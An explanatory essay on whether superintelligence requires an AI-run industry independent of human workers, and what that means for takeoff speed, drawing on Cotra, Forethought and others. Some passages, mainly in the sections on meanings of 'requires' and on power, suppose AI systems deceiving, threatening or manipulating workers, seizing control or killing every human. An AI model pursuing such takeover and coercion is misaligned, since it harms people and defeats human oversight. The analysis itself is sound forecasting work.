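# Does superintelligence require physical independence from humans, and what would that mean for takeoff speed?

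## The argument and its premises

Artificial intelligence runs on equipment that people build, power and repair. Debate about how quickly AI might go from human-level ability to far beyond it has mostly concerned how fast programs can produce better programs. Another argument is that an AI could not keep growing more intelligent for long without an industry to supply chips and electricity, and that replacing the people who now run that industry with machines would take years. If so, the transition would be slower than software alone would allow.

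The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay on automating physical labour, quotes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". This definition sets a level of performance but doesn't specify whether the system is still improving or who keeps it supplied with power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a lower threshold and is roughly an AI that can do the cognitive work humans do. The same essay counts a system as AGI if it can automate essentially all remote work.

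Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI improving the process that produces AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term both when humans still do almost all of the work and when AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system. Under this definition, RSI can begin long before machines can operate without people.

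The idea that such a process could run away goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reproduced in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this argument implies the step repeats, with one AI creating a second, which creates a third, and so on.

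Good's inference depends on machines designing better machines, but each design still has to be built. If the new machine is a program, this takes as long as training it, while a better chip needs a factory. Writers in Good's tradition have generally expected most of the progress to come from software. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post that sets out Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff, puts the time from human-level AI to superintelligence at "minutes to years". One step in that case is that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system smarter, will not grow much once the AI itself does most of the improving. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an influential 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that automated researchers could probably compress a decade of progress in algorithms into less than a year.

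Such a researcher depends on a great deal of physical infrastructure. An AI model runs on specialised chips in large buildings that need power, cooling and networking. The chips begin as high-purity quartz from a few specialised mines. Manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon wafers, then use lithography machines, which print patterns with light, to help etch circuits into them. Chip factories (fabs) need machine tools and refined materials from other factories, and all these factories need electricity, roads and bridges. Things wear out throughout this AI supply chain, so it needs repair crews as well as builders.

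Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humanity. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes AI timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which is how quickly things change after that. The chapter calls a takeoff slow if it lasts months or years and fast if it lasts days or hours. But the length of a takeoff depends on where it starts and ends, and writers choose different points. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The same forecast therefore gives a takeoff of up to four years if measured from 20% of jobs, but a year or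 less if measured from 100%.

Where takeoff is defined to end matters even more for an argument about industry. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, distinguishes automating AI research from automating AI production, meaning the whole stack of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants. She expects research to be automated first. Takeoff could be over before any fab runs without people if it ends when AI outclasses human researchers, but not if it ends when machines outclass people at production.

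### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument that takeoff must wait for industry combines claims from several writers. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post, comes closest to making the whole argument but does not draw its conclusion. It describes AI systems that can build their own successors by 2028–2032 but learn slowly, because each round of training takes weeks or months of computing. More computing power would shorten the rounds, but from about 2032 shortages of chip-making machines and skilled workers slow its growth, and the next large increase has to wait for robots that build robots.

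On the post's figures, the robot-run industry can support as much new computing as human industry by 2034–2039. If it then doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in a decade. Training rounds shrink in proportion, and the inventions needed for superintelligence arrive by 2050 at the latest. The post offers this as an upper bound. Its author gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032 and allows that a breakthrough in algorithms could set off growth from software alone at any time. The robot industry is there as the slow route, the one that still works if nobody finds a quick one. The full argument makes that industry a requirement:

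1. A superintelligence must be able to keep raising its own intelligence.
2. Beyond some point, this needs more or better hardware and more energy.
3. Hardware and energy come from an industry that runs on human labour.
4. So continued growth needs an industry that runs without humans.
5. Building such an industry takes time, and intelligence can shorten that time only in part.

Therefore takeoff is slower than software alone suggests.

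Premise 1 does not follow from Bostrom's definition, because an intellect that greatly exceeded ours and then stopped improving would still qualify. Good's reasoning supports the weaker claim that the machine could design its successor. The premise is more plausible as a prediction. Cotra, for instance, expects that an AI population able to sustain itself would also quickly train much more capable systems. The argument also does not need the word "must". If the milestone that ends takeoff lies far above the first superintelligence, reaching it requires continued growth, whatever we call the systems along the way.

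The argument departs from Good's tradition in its claim about hardware. Cotra accepts a version of this claim. She thinks AIs could at first multiply by making their code more efficient, but would "eventually mine out pure software improvements" and have to enlarge their physical footprint. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, made an earlier and much stronger version of the claim. It modelled a single ability, prediction, and found the barriers to improvement through algorithms alone prohibitively high, so a system would need faster hardware and better data before it could predict better. One abstract task is weak support for such a broad conclusion, and later estimates leave far more room for software improvements. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that room at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software),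 with large uncertainty. The hardware claim also depends heavily on whether extra research effort can replace computing power when ideas need testing, which is the main question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Premise 2 is hard to deny as long as "some point" stays vague, but the argument matters only if that point comes before the end of takeoff.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the same condition into a formal model. A system can run only if the computing it requires is no greater than the computing that existing infrastructure supports:

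C_req ≤ C_phys

Power, cooling and data centres expand only as fast as they can be built, so AI may work out how to build a more capable system before there is enough capacity to deploy it. The wait lengthens the interval between AGI and superintelligence. Its length depends on how much spare capacity exists at the start and how fast capacity grows. The paper's illustration assumes growth of 0.25 a year, a doubling about every three years, but an industry run by machines might grow a good deal faster.

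The least disputed premise is that this industry runs on human labour. Cotra observes in *Planned Obsolescence* that removing all the people from any major sector would still cut its output by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but the fields would go untilled without people to operate the machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates how long this will remain true with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Lee stresses that the remaining jobs are scattered, so if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that a robot cannot. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* makes a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's forecasts, arguing that nobody can ramp up production of one high-end product without ramping up production of all its components, and that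 the steps people have to carry out are slow.

The step to premise 4 is the weakest in the argument. An industry that runs on human labour need not shed that labour to grow, and human-run industry has grown for two centuries. The step needs a further assumption that people will at some stage be unwilling to do the work, or that there will be too few of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect too few. Machines have so far complemented workers, so adding more machines eventually leaves output limited by the number of workers. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, the industrial base could keep growing through many doublings without meeting that limit. Independence is therefore a condition for growing fast for a long time, but an AI content to grow at the pace of its human suppliers would not need it.

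The plainest support for premise 5 is a comparison of delays. According to Forethought, training a leading AI model takes about three months, getting a new chip design through the factories and into use takes many months, and building a fab takes years. Once a powerful AI system exists, its owners can run millions of copies at once. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects that factories would take years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even after someone develops a perfect one.

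*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a superintelligence could simply invent its way around these delays. In its simulations, agents search for productive actions. When the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent acting at random finds what it needs quickly, and superintelligence speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.8. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when there are many possibilities and the evidence is noisy. In the physical world, those conditions call for many experiments, which take time. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff through new physical technology therefore has to explain how the tests would get done so quickly.

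The dilemma applies to invention, but a robot-run industry might not need much invention. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that scaling up production does not depend on new science once the designs exist, and estimates that making the robots at scale would take only a few years. Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation or cultural drag would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Lee thinks getting from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones would take 10 to 20 years. Both the short and the long estimates fit the answer "only in part", but they imply very different takeoff speeds.

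The conclusion is therefore comparative and doesn't specify how long takeoff would last. A four-year takeoff would satisfy it if software alone would have taken one year. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* goes further, arguing that people who imagine society transforming very quickly are really imagining the whole economy improving itself, and that removing humans from that process entirely would be very difficult. It argues that even much better robots would not bring a "hard", or very fast, takeoff because so much would still depend on human time. This claim is about how quickly the world changes, and AI systems could become far more intelligent in the meantime.

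### Three meanings of "requires"

The claim that superintelligence requires physical independence can mean that a system physically dependent on humans would not count as superintelligent, that its growth would stall, or that humans could stop it. People often treat an argument for one of these claims as if it supported another.

Suppose an AI outthinks all the world's scientists, and an electrical transformer fails at the data centre where it runs. This heavy device converts grid power to a voltage the site can use. The AI can diagnose the fault and write flawless instructions for replacing the unit, but it controls no robot that can do the job. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* counts maintenance and repair among the hardest physical work to automate, because breakdowns are non-routine and repairs often require dexterity in cramped spaces.

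If superintelligence required physical independence by definition, this AI would not qualify. That seems wrong, because it is as good at physics as it was before the failure and is plainly superintelligent by Bostrom's standard. People can define a milestone that includes independence, as Cotra does with "self-sufficient AI" and as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, did in a working definition of AGI. But adding independence to the definition of superintelligence would lengthen the measured takeoff only by setting a later endpoint, and every event would still happen on the same date.

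The causal claim depends on whether the utility sends a repair crew. If it does, the AI loses some time and carries on. If it doesn't, the AI has to work with whatever power remains. It can still improve its software, so growth need not stop immediately, but it cannot add chips, and each further failure leaves it with fewer resources. Only the causal claim implies a slower takeoff, and only where human labour is missing or too scarce to support the pace the AI could otherwise sustain.

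How much an AI's dependence on human workers matters strategically depends on whether they could refuse to work and whether anyone would ask them to. The AI might pay them well, deceive them or threaten them. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In her view, AIs would need to be self-sufficient only in a more extreme case, if they were to kill every human and survive. Conversely, an AI with enough willing workers might never have its growth slowed by a lack of repairs, but those workers could still halt it by staying home.

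## What counts as physical independence

Humans can halt an AI by refusing to work only if it has no machines to do their jobs. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) gives the most exact account of what an AI would need to stop depending on human workers. It considers a population of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died.

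Physical independence is the ability of AI systems to maintain and expand their supply chain with no human labour. It is a slightly weaker condition than Cotra's, which includes the word "indefinitely". To meet hers, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on just to stay switched on. To keep multiplying over many orders of magnitude after the software savings ran out, they would also have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their factories, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra concludes that they would need science far beyond the human frontier. An industry that ran without people for twenty years and then exhausted an ore it couldn't replace would fail her test, but twenty years might be long enough for a takeoff.

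Cotra nevertheless describes the threshold as minimal, and in one respect it is, because the AIs only have to make copies of themselves, which need not be any smarter. She expects the AIs to train more capable successors as well, but deliberately leaves this out of the threshold.

Cotra's test also depends on deployment. Suppose AI systems could run every power station through robots, but the owners still use human crews. If everyone died, the AIs would know how to maintain the grid but might still lose power before they could make the robots. They would be capable of self-sufficiency but not yet self-sufficient, though Cotra allows that they might find some creative way out. She sees it as an advantage that the test depends on deployment. She expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate as soon as AIs can do the work, and thinks that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement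 with her about the future. Including deployment also suits the argument about takeoff, which depends on how long it takes to build things, because a test of capability alone would leave that time out.

In a December 2024 post on X, which Coinlive carried in translation, Vitalik Buterin defined AGI as an AI that could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans vanished and it was moved into a robot body. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference between a tool that relies on constant human input and a self-sufficient form of life. Cotra notes that the definition is similar to her own milestone. The main difference is that Buterin assumes the AI is given a body. An AI confined to a data centre could therefore meet his definition before anyone had built a useful robot, but it would not meet Cotra's until the robots were at work. Whether an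 AI meets Buterin's definition also depends heavily on how many bodies it gets, since restarting the chip industry with one robot would be much harder than running it with a hundred million.

Buterin treats superintelligence as a separate, later stage that begins when human involvement no longer adds anything to productivity. According to the version in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, this happened in board games only within the past decade. If productivity includes physical work, superintelligence in this sense requires physical independence, because any worker the AI still needs adds to productivity.

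### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra places that endpoint on a scale. For any sector of the economy, let *h* be the share of output that would disappear if people stopped doing any of the work, and *m* the share that would disappear without the machines. Her three thresholds are then:

- **Adequacy:** *h* falls below 100%. Machines can produce something without people, however slowly.
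- **Parity:** *h* falls below *m*. Losing the machines would now cost more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** *h* falls below zero. Output rises when the people leave.

Farming has not reached adequacy. Cotra thinks yields would drop by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines and worked like medieval peasants, so *m* is very high. But *h* is still 100%, because yields would drop to zero without people. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because people and machines complement each other, so the share of work that machines do is a poor guide to independence.

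Chess has passed all three thresholds. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would now enter only computers. A human partner could avoid weakening the computer's play by deferring to it on every move, but feeding the human would still add to the cost.

Cotra applies the scale separately to AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones, each with its own forecast date. An AI could reach supremacy in research while *h* in production remained at 100%. She also proposes a milestone for "full automation" of research, which is reached when the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She places this milestone somewhat beyond parity, and a company could reach it without owning any robots.

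Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency, but production can be adequate without being self-sufficient. If 100 million AI chips are in use and each lasts five years, the AIs need 20 million new chips a year to keep that number constant. If the fabs can make only 2 million a year without people, production has reached adequacy because output is above zero, but the number of working chips will fall until it settles at 10 million. Even sustaining 10 million requires the machines to keep the fabs running. If lithography machines fail faster than robots can replace them, chip production eventually stops too. Physical independence requires the machines to replace everything essential at least as fast as it wears out, with some capacity left over for expansion.

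Cotra places supremacy in production well past the point of "barely self-sufficient AI". She argues that AIs and robots would need such a wide range of skills to reach it that people would be "worse than useless" at almost any physical goal with a measurable outcome, from mining ore to sending something into space.

An AI that dismissed its human workers between adequacy and supremacy would slow its own production, so a newly independent system trying to grow quickly would have a reason to keep them. The speedup in growth also need not coincide with independence. Growth speeds up when robots add a lot to output, which can happen while millions of people still work beside them.

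It would also be hard to know when AI had become independent, because nobody will test this by removing all the people. Cotra expects that adequacy in research will be hard to spot because no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just manage it. For self-sufficiency, she predicts a period in which AIs do most of the research and development, many robots are at work, and people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, but it is unclear how replaceable those people are.

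### How many people, and what they know

To judge how much an AI-run industry still depends on humans, we need to know how hard its workers are to replace as well as how many there are. Suppose one industry needs a million people to carry, bolt and clean things, following instructions from a headset. Almost anyone could do these jobs, and a replacement could start the same day. Another industry needs only two hundred engineers, but they keep its lithography machines in tolerance using tacit knowledge, skill that they have never written down. If they all quit, hiring two hundred other people won't help, so this industry is more fragile than the first despite having far fewer workers.

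AI-directed human labour, in which people follow an AI's instructions, still requires people to do the physical work but no longer requires them to have expertise. That could speed up growth considerably where trained workers are scarce. It would also make it harder for any one group of workers to hold out for better terms. But such an industry still fails Cotra's test completely, because it would stop if everyone died.

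How long an AI could run without human help also matters. An AI with warehouses full of spare chips and electrical transformers could outlast a strike that would shut down one with no reserves. People who debate AI takeover in online forums disagree widely about how little equipment an AI would need to start again. Some think that a solar-powered chip and one remotely operated robot could scavenge parts and build more robots. Others reply that this equipment also depends on modern industry and would fail within weeks or months. Under Cotra's definition, the two sides disagree about whether the machines left behind could rebuild an industry before they broke down, which the definition doesn't settle.

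Financial independence is a much weaker condition than physical independence. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* describes a developer, known as Sigil, who announced an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human" and presented it as the birth of superintelligent life. Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong." Even if the announcement were accurate, an AI that pays for its own servers could switch suppliers but would still need one. People would still do all the physical work behind the service, and without them the AI would stop running when the data centre lost power.

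### Independence, intelligence and power

A soil bacterium can live without human help. It draws energy and materials from its surroundings, repairs itself and divides. It has little or no intelligence, yet no AI system is close to being as self-sufficient.

Human scientists have general intelligence but depend on other people physically. They eat food that farmers grow and work in buildings that other people heat. *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. The survey is a useful test because it treats a system's body, environment and goals as one whole. It ranks one system above another if the first can complete every task the second can, and more. By this measure, a robot body that lets an AI repair an electrical transformer makes the AI more capable. But it would be strange to require a superintelligence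 to do all its own maintenance when the scientist who sets the standard for general intelligence can't.

Power is also distinct from physical independence. A state that imports its fuel may have excellent scientists and a formidable army, but if the imports stop, it lives on its reserves and then slows down. Whether this makes the state weak depends on whether its suppliers would act together and whether it could force them to deliver. An AI that ruled through willing workers would similarly depend on the people it commanded. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described how such power could become concentrated. If between one and five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, around ten minds would get to decide almost everything. They could do this without doing any of their own repairs.

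Power can also lead to independence. Cotra points out that AIs could manipulate or coerce people into building infrastructure that would later make those people unnecessary, as the misaligned AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*. But AIs could also be independent without being powerful. A barely self-sufficient population of AIs might own a few slow fabs that an air force could quickly destroy.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, defines superintelligence without reference to independence. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI with the capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that could overthrow a government with the help of human followers would fall under the ban, even if it needed those followers to keep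 its power on. This makes sense for a law meant to prevent such a takeover, because waiting for AI to become self-sufficient could mean acting too late.

### Should the word include independence?

The best reason to include physical independence in the definition of "superintelligence" is that AI can meet a purely cognitive definition without causing any of the upheaval people associate with the word. In July 2026, the economist Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AGI or ASI (artificial superintelligence) "is certainly here", citing AI's success with open problems in mathematics. Yet people still drove to work and collected their pay much as before, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier. If superintelligence can arrive without displacing truck drivers, a forecast of its arrival is little help in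 predicting when physical industry will change.

Cotra proposed her milestone out of a similar frustration. People were arguing over whether Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, already met OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Cotra thought it did not, but found the dispute uninteresting because phrases such as "cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different people. Asking whether AIs could survive human extinction makes the disagreement explicit. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and suspects that many people who think AGI has already arrived would find that forecast absolutely crazy.

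These are good reasons to have a name for self-sufficient AI, which Cotra has supplied, but not to call it superintelligence. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says self-sufficient AI might never happen. If it never does and independence is part of the definition, no AI will ever count as a superintelligence, even one in a data centre that outthinks every scientist for a century and directs all of human industry. We would then need a different word for that system, though "superintelligence" is the obvious one.

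A definition that includes independence must also specify which machines belong to the superintelligence. In a forum exchange about what a "single superintelligence" would have to include, one participant argued that hardware wears out, so the system must keep replacing its parts, and making each part involves many others. The code also varies, and some variants spread more than others. The participant concluded that a superintelligence that maintains itself is a changing population of connected components, which will evolve in ways that no controller inside it can contain. The point about wear is hard to dispute, but the step to uncontrollable evolution is weaker. A fab can check each chip against a stored design and software can detect copying errors, so variation need not build up as it does in living things.

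*Substrate Needs Convergence* argues that AGI will come under evolutionary pressure to expand until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. The theory covers only AI comprehensive enough to form "fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems". It doesn't apply to an AI that still needs human repair crews, unless that AI later becomes self-sufficient, although the paper words its conclusion as a warning about AGI in general.

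There is no single right answer to what counts as part of a superintelligence. If it is just a model and its chips, it depends on fabs, mines and a power grid. If it also includes those things and the robots that run them, as Cotra's population does, the same machines count as self-sufficient. If it included the human workers too, it would no longer depend on people, because they would be part of it. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research takes roughly this last position. In a talk covered in Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), Weyl described superintelligence as a collective system that encompasses all living things and has existed for thousands of years. By that definition, a superintelligence independent of humans would be a contradiction in terms. Weyl's definition therefore rules out the independence that Buterin's requires, even though the two could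 agree on all the physical facts, such as who runs the fabs and who repairs them.

The definitional reading therefore can't support a prediction about takeoff, and it can mislead. Someone might show that "superintelligence", defined to include a robot-run industry, is decades away, and then conclude that we have decades before AI outthinks us. President Trump's September 2026 order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government documents, reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, did not make any AI system more capable.

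A choice of definition can make premise 1 true as well. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) ranks AI systems by level and defines AGI and superintelligence largely by how fast they improve themselves. It includes a proof that, under certain conditions, an agent at level 3 eventually reaches level 5 and becomes better than humans at any task. A superintelligence defined this way has to keep raising its own intelligence, but the definition doesn't require it to make its own chips. An AI that buys chips from human-run fabs and trains its successor on them is still improving itself. Its suppliers slow it down only if it needs more hardware than they can deliver, and how soon that happens depends on how much smarter it can become with the chips it already has.

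## How far intelligence can grow on existing hardware

Suppose every chip factory closed tomorrow but the data centres kept running. AI systems could then improve only their software. If that were enough to take them far beyond human ability, takeoff would end before anyone needed a chip factory without human workers, so physical independence would come after superintelligence. The need for more hardware (premise 2) would arise too late to slow takeoff.

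### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which better AI could help produce still better AI. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and the techniques developers apply to a model after its main training. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes lithography machines). The chips get faster, but the number of factories stays the same. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

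| Loop | Work AI takes over | People still needed | Chance it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Everyone who designs, makes, powers and repairs hardware | about 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Everyone who does physical work in the supply chain | about 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
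| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Power-plant crews and others outside the chip industry, until machines replace them too | about 80% | 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

The probabilities and room for growth in the table are Forethought's rough estimates, which leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order listed, with earlier loops still running when later ones start. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops.

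AI could go through the first two loops without becoming any more independent of humans. Forethought estimates a millionfold improvement in chips from the second loop, and people could still be running the factories that make those chips. AI would then have the hardware that premise 2 requires without the machine-run industry in premise 4.

The figure of twelve orders of magnitude for software comes from a comparison with the brain. Forethought supposes that training the first AI at the level of top human experts will take about 10^29 arithmetic operations, while a person learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore cut training computation by a factor of 100,000, and Forethought guesses that software could improve by another seven orders of magnitude. If computing power and ability stay related as they have been, twelve orders of magnitude would equal about four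 jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Four such jumps from human level seem like enough for superintelligence, but nobody has a scale for checking this. One or two might not be enough, so it matters how far the software loop gets before it slows down.

### When software progress speeds up

Whether the loop speeds up depends on what economists call the returns to research, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency (*S*) doubles when cumulative research effort (*E*) doubles, so *S* is proportional to *E^r*.

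On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. But ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The time for a doubling, compared with the previous one, is therefore

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This ratio is below 1 when *r* is above 1, so each doubling is quicker than the last, while doublings slow down when *r* is below 1. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows the formula's results for those values and a few others, assuming the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

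| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 61% | 2 days | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 0.4 | 283% | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |

Growth from software alone stops after a few doublings at the low end of the range and is complete in little more than a year at the high end. We can infer very little about takeoff from estimates that allow both cases, which explains why Forethought gives the software loop only an even chance of accelerating.

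The value of *r* can also change along the way. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that returns over a limited stretch can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because better returns later can make up for poor ones. A measured value above 1 is evidence for acceleration only within the range measured.

The falling cost of using AI is one sign of how fast its efficiency is improving. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) puts this decline at six times the pace at which computing itself got cheaper, so better chips probably account for only a small part of it.

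The price decline slows over time for any one level of ability. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish press report on the same research, reports a price decline of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. In yearly terms, the decline slowed from about 75-fold to less than fivefold. The rate also varies widely by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

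None of this gives a value for *r*, because the studies measure research output but not the effort that went in. Doing an old task more efficiently is also different from doing a new one. And computing capacity was growing too, by 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's findings. Software has never had to improve on a fixed stock of chips, so any claim about what would happen in that case is an extrapolation.

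### Whether experiments run short of chips

The calculation with *r* counts only researchers as research effort. But AI researchers test ideas by training models, and adding researchers doesn't by itself increase the number of tests that fixed hardware can run. Suppose a project takes a month of thinking and a month of experiments. AI that thinks a thousand times faster will finish it in just over a month instead of two. On this view, a shortage of chips limits the software loop almost at once, and premise 2 applies from the start of takeoff.

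Those who expect a software explosion reply that researchers can manage with less computing power. They can run smaller experiments, stop the hopeless ones early, or work out the answer without running anything. The two sides disagree about how much these methods can reduce the need for computing power. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think both sides rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that running experiments on the question would be the best way to fix this.

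Data from inside AI companies hasn't settled how far intelligence can grow on existing hardware. OpenAI found that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But its researchers had both more help from AI and more computing power by then, so the record could be due to either. OpenAI expects that computing power could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

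Small experiments are a good way to save computing only if their results carry over to large models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a case where they didn't. Anthropic set nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI behave as people intend. A weak model had to teach a stronger one, and the score measured how much of its ability the stronger model kept despite the poor teaching, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 in five more days. These experiments used small models, and when Anthropic tried the winning method on one of its production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

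*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is the most direct measurement of the other kind of saving, choosing better experiments. It set eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard.

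Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing power, a multiplier of 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In this setting, replacing an expert researcher with Opus 5.5 improves judgement enough to have about the same effect as running every experiment on a chip 2.3 times as fast.

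This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck view. It is weaker evidence for a software explosion, mostly for reasons that Jaffe and Sherburn give themselves. Their tasks fit on one chip and have a quick, reliable score, unlike research on the largest models. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by at least half, though with so few tasks that could be chance. AI models are reaching good solutions much sooner, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

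More thinking can also replace some experiments. Claude Opus 5.0, an older model, became about 1.4 times as efficient with computing when it was made to keep reasoning between experiments instead of sitting idle. This cost 53% more money, and the uncertainty range includes no gain in efficiency. In another test, models predicted the results of experiments. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. A researcher who could close the rest would need to run very few experiments of this kind, but on the present trend models won't close 90% of the gap until about 2030.

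When Jaffe and Sherburn also fed their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone sets off runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that judgement improves as fast on the largest experiments as on one chip.

### Whether AI can invent new methods

Twelve orders of magnitude of software progress would surely require new ideas as well as good tuning. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI with access to the literature classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it labeled none as inventions, meaning submissions with a component found nowhere in published work. There were also none in another 1,600 or so experiments from the best runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned existing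 recipes and 8% modified a component. So the result doesn't show that AI is worse at invention than people, and forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent something.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a longer and more open-ended trial from July 2026, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a tiny sample. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on these trials from AI as Normal Technology, adds that even if agents gain the creativity and judgement they lack, computing limits and the need for real-world data could still slow progress.

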